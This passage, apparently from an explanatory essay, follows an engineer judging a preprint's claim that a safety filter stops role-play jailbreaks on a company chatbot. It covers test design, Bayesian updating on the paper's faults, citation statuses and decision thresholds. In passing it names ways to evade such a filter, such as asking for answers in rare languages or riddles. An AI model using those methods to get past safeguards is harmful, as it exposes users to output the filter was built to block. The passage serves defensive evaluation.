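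A filter that blocked every reply would pass perfectly, so she also runs 50 ordinary customer questions and counts how many answers the filter blocks. The chatbot and filter calls would cost a few dollars, and a day of her time perhaps $500. An agent might run the test for less, since confirmed reproductions by agents in the RECLAIM study cost $66 each on average, including all the failed attempts. She would still want to read the replies herself, because she doesn't have the authors' scoring rule.

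If the company decides to install the filter, she should try another 50 attacks designed to get past it, for example by telling the chatbot to answer in a rare language or in riddles, because real attackers will try such methods. If these attacks succeed, that wouldn't contradict Arden and Voss, who never claimed to have tested them.

### Updating the odds

Before she runs the test, the engineer estimates the probability of the weaker claim, that the filter keeps role-play attacks below 20%. If the paper had no faults, she would put this probability at 60 to 80%, which makes the odds against the claim between 0.25 and 0.67.

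Next she considers the faults. Dead links are rare among recent security papers. Rani and Rossow failed to download 24 of 1,916 artifacts, or 1.3%, and Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, found that security researchers have moved toward more stable hosting. Under the bound on the likelihood ratio, a dead link could therefore multiply the odds that a paper is unsound by as much as 80. But nobody has shown that dead links are more common in unsound papers, and they often have ordinary causes. One program went offline while Frattini and colleagues were writing to authors, because its authors had changed employers and nobody maintained the website. GitHub also shows the same error page for a private repository as for a deleted one, so Arden and Voss may not have made theirs public yet.

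A missing appendix can have an equally innocent explanation. Rani and Rossow's own preprint refers readers to "Appendix ??" for the prompts, but that is no reason to doubt its counts.

The missing appendix, the dead link and the mismatch in the numbers could all come from one rushed upload, so the engineer gives them a single likelihood ratio of between 1 and 3. A ratio of 1 means that the faults are no more common in unsound papers than in sound ones, and 3 is about as high as she can justify without better data. With a ratio of 1, her belief in the claim stays at 60%. With a ratio of 3, the odds against the claim rise from 0.67 to 2, and her belief falls to 33%. If she had counted the three faults separately and given each a ratio of 3, it would have fallen to 5%.

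The range of 33 to 80% is wide because she knows so little, and the one-day test would narrow it a lot.

| | Lowest belief | Highest belief |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 33% | 80% |
| After five or fewer successes | 91% | 99% |
| After six or more successes | 1% | 9% |

The last two rows assume that she has rebuilt the filter correctly and that the true success rate is either 4.5% or 20%. If the rate were 10%, the filter would meet the company's needs but fail the test 38% of the time, so if she counts six or seven successes, she should write more attacks before rejecting the filter.

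### A status and a sentence for citing it

Readers of the engineer's report need to know what kind of support the claim has, as well as how likely the claim is to be true. Three statuses cover most cases, and each applies to one claim on a particular date, not to the whole paper.

| Status | When to use it | How to cite the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independently confirmed | People outside the team have tested the claim, and their result agrees with it | "Arden and Voss report that the filter stops most role-play attacks. In our test on the same chatbot, 2 of 50 new attacks succeeded with the filter and 24 without it." |
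| Reported but unchecked | Readers have only the authors' word | "Arden and Voss (preprint, version 2) report that the filter cut successful role-play attacks from 48% to 3% of 200 prompts, although their table implies 4.5%. We could not obtain their code or prompts, and by 7 October 2026 we had found no independent test." |
| Contradicted | A test or calculation conflicts with the claim, and the checker has looked for mistakes of their own | "Arden and Voss report that the filter stops most role-play attacks. In our test on the same chatbot, 14 of 50 new attacks succeeded with the filter and 24 without it." |

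Before the engineer's test, the claim is reported but unchecked. The exact figure of 3% has the same status, because the abstract and the table are both correct under one of the four explanations. If she had tried to rebuild the filter but couldn't get it running, the claim would still be unchecked, since she would have tested nothing.

The citation should include the version number, because the authors may correct the table in a later version. It should also give her counts, so readers who disagree with her choice of status can judge for themselves.

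### How much belief each use requires

The same evidence can be enough for one purpose and far too little for another. Acting on a claim makes sense when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, which happens when belief is above

loss if the claim is false / (loss if it is false + gain if it is true)

The ratios below are invented, but they show how quickly the required belief rises.

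| Use | Loss compared with gain | Belief needed | What to do at 33–80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading further | 1 to 9 | 10% | Read it |
| Building a research project on it | 1 to 1 | 50% | Run the one-day test first |
| Relying on the filter as the only safeguard | 19 to 1 | 95% | Don't, and run a larger test |
| Requiring all companies to use it | 99 to 1 | 99% | Wait for several independent tests |

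A researcher who wants to read the related literature doesn't need to email anyone, because even the lowest estimate is well above 10%. A day's test is worth the time for someone planning a two-month project, because the estimates lie on both sides of 50% and the result could easily change the decision.

The company's choice depends on how it would use the filter. If it adds the filter to its existing protections, a false claim would waste some money and slow down replies, so a pass in the one-day test would be good enough. If it plans to dismiss the people who now review suspicious conversations, it would rely on the filter much more. Even after a pass, the engineer's lowest estimate would be 91%, below the required 95%, so she would need to test the filter against more attacks, including ones designed to defeat it.

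The engineer's test covers one chatbot, but a government rule making the filter compulsory would apply to hundreds. The rule might also stay in force for years after attackers had learned to get round the filter. Officials would therefore need tests by several teams on different chatbots, and a date for repeating them.

### Trusting a safety claim and dismissing a warning

Now suppose Arden and Voss had written a warning instead. They report that a new role-play attack gets past the company's existing protections 48% of the time, and their paper has the same missing appendix, dead link and inconsistent numbers. The engineer might well believe this claim as much as the first one, but she should respond to it differently.

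If she wrongly trusts a claim of safety, the company may remove a safeguard it needs. If she wrongly dismisses a warning, the company leaves open a hole that attackers can use. Testing the warning costs about $500. If an undetected hole would cost the company $50,000, the test is worth running even if she thinks the warning has only a 2% chance of being true, though it would be reckless to remove a safeguard on evidence that weak.

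Warnings like this are also easier to confirm, because one success shows that the attack can work, while a filter that stopped all 50 of her attacks could still let through about 6% of attacks in the long run.

This is not a reason to act on every alarm. Security companies can profit from frightening their customers, and a warning can do harm if it draws money away from more serious problems. A company that believed the withdrawn ransomware paper and spent its budget on defences against AI, instead of on stolen passwords and old software, could have ended up less safe. People would also stop attending emergency meetings if every faulty preprint led to one.

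The low threshold applies to responses that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as testing the attack or keeping more detailed logs for a month. Shutting down the chatbot permanently would be expensive and hard to reverse. A government that wanted to ban the chatbot because of the warning would need evidence about as strong as it would need to make the filter compulsory.
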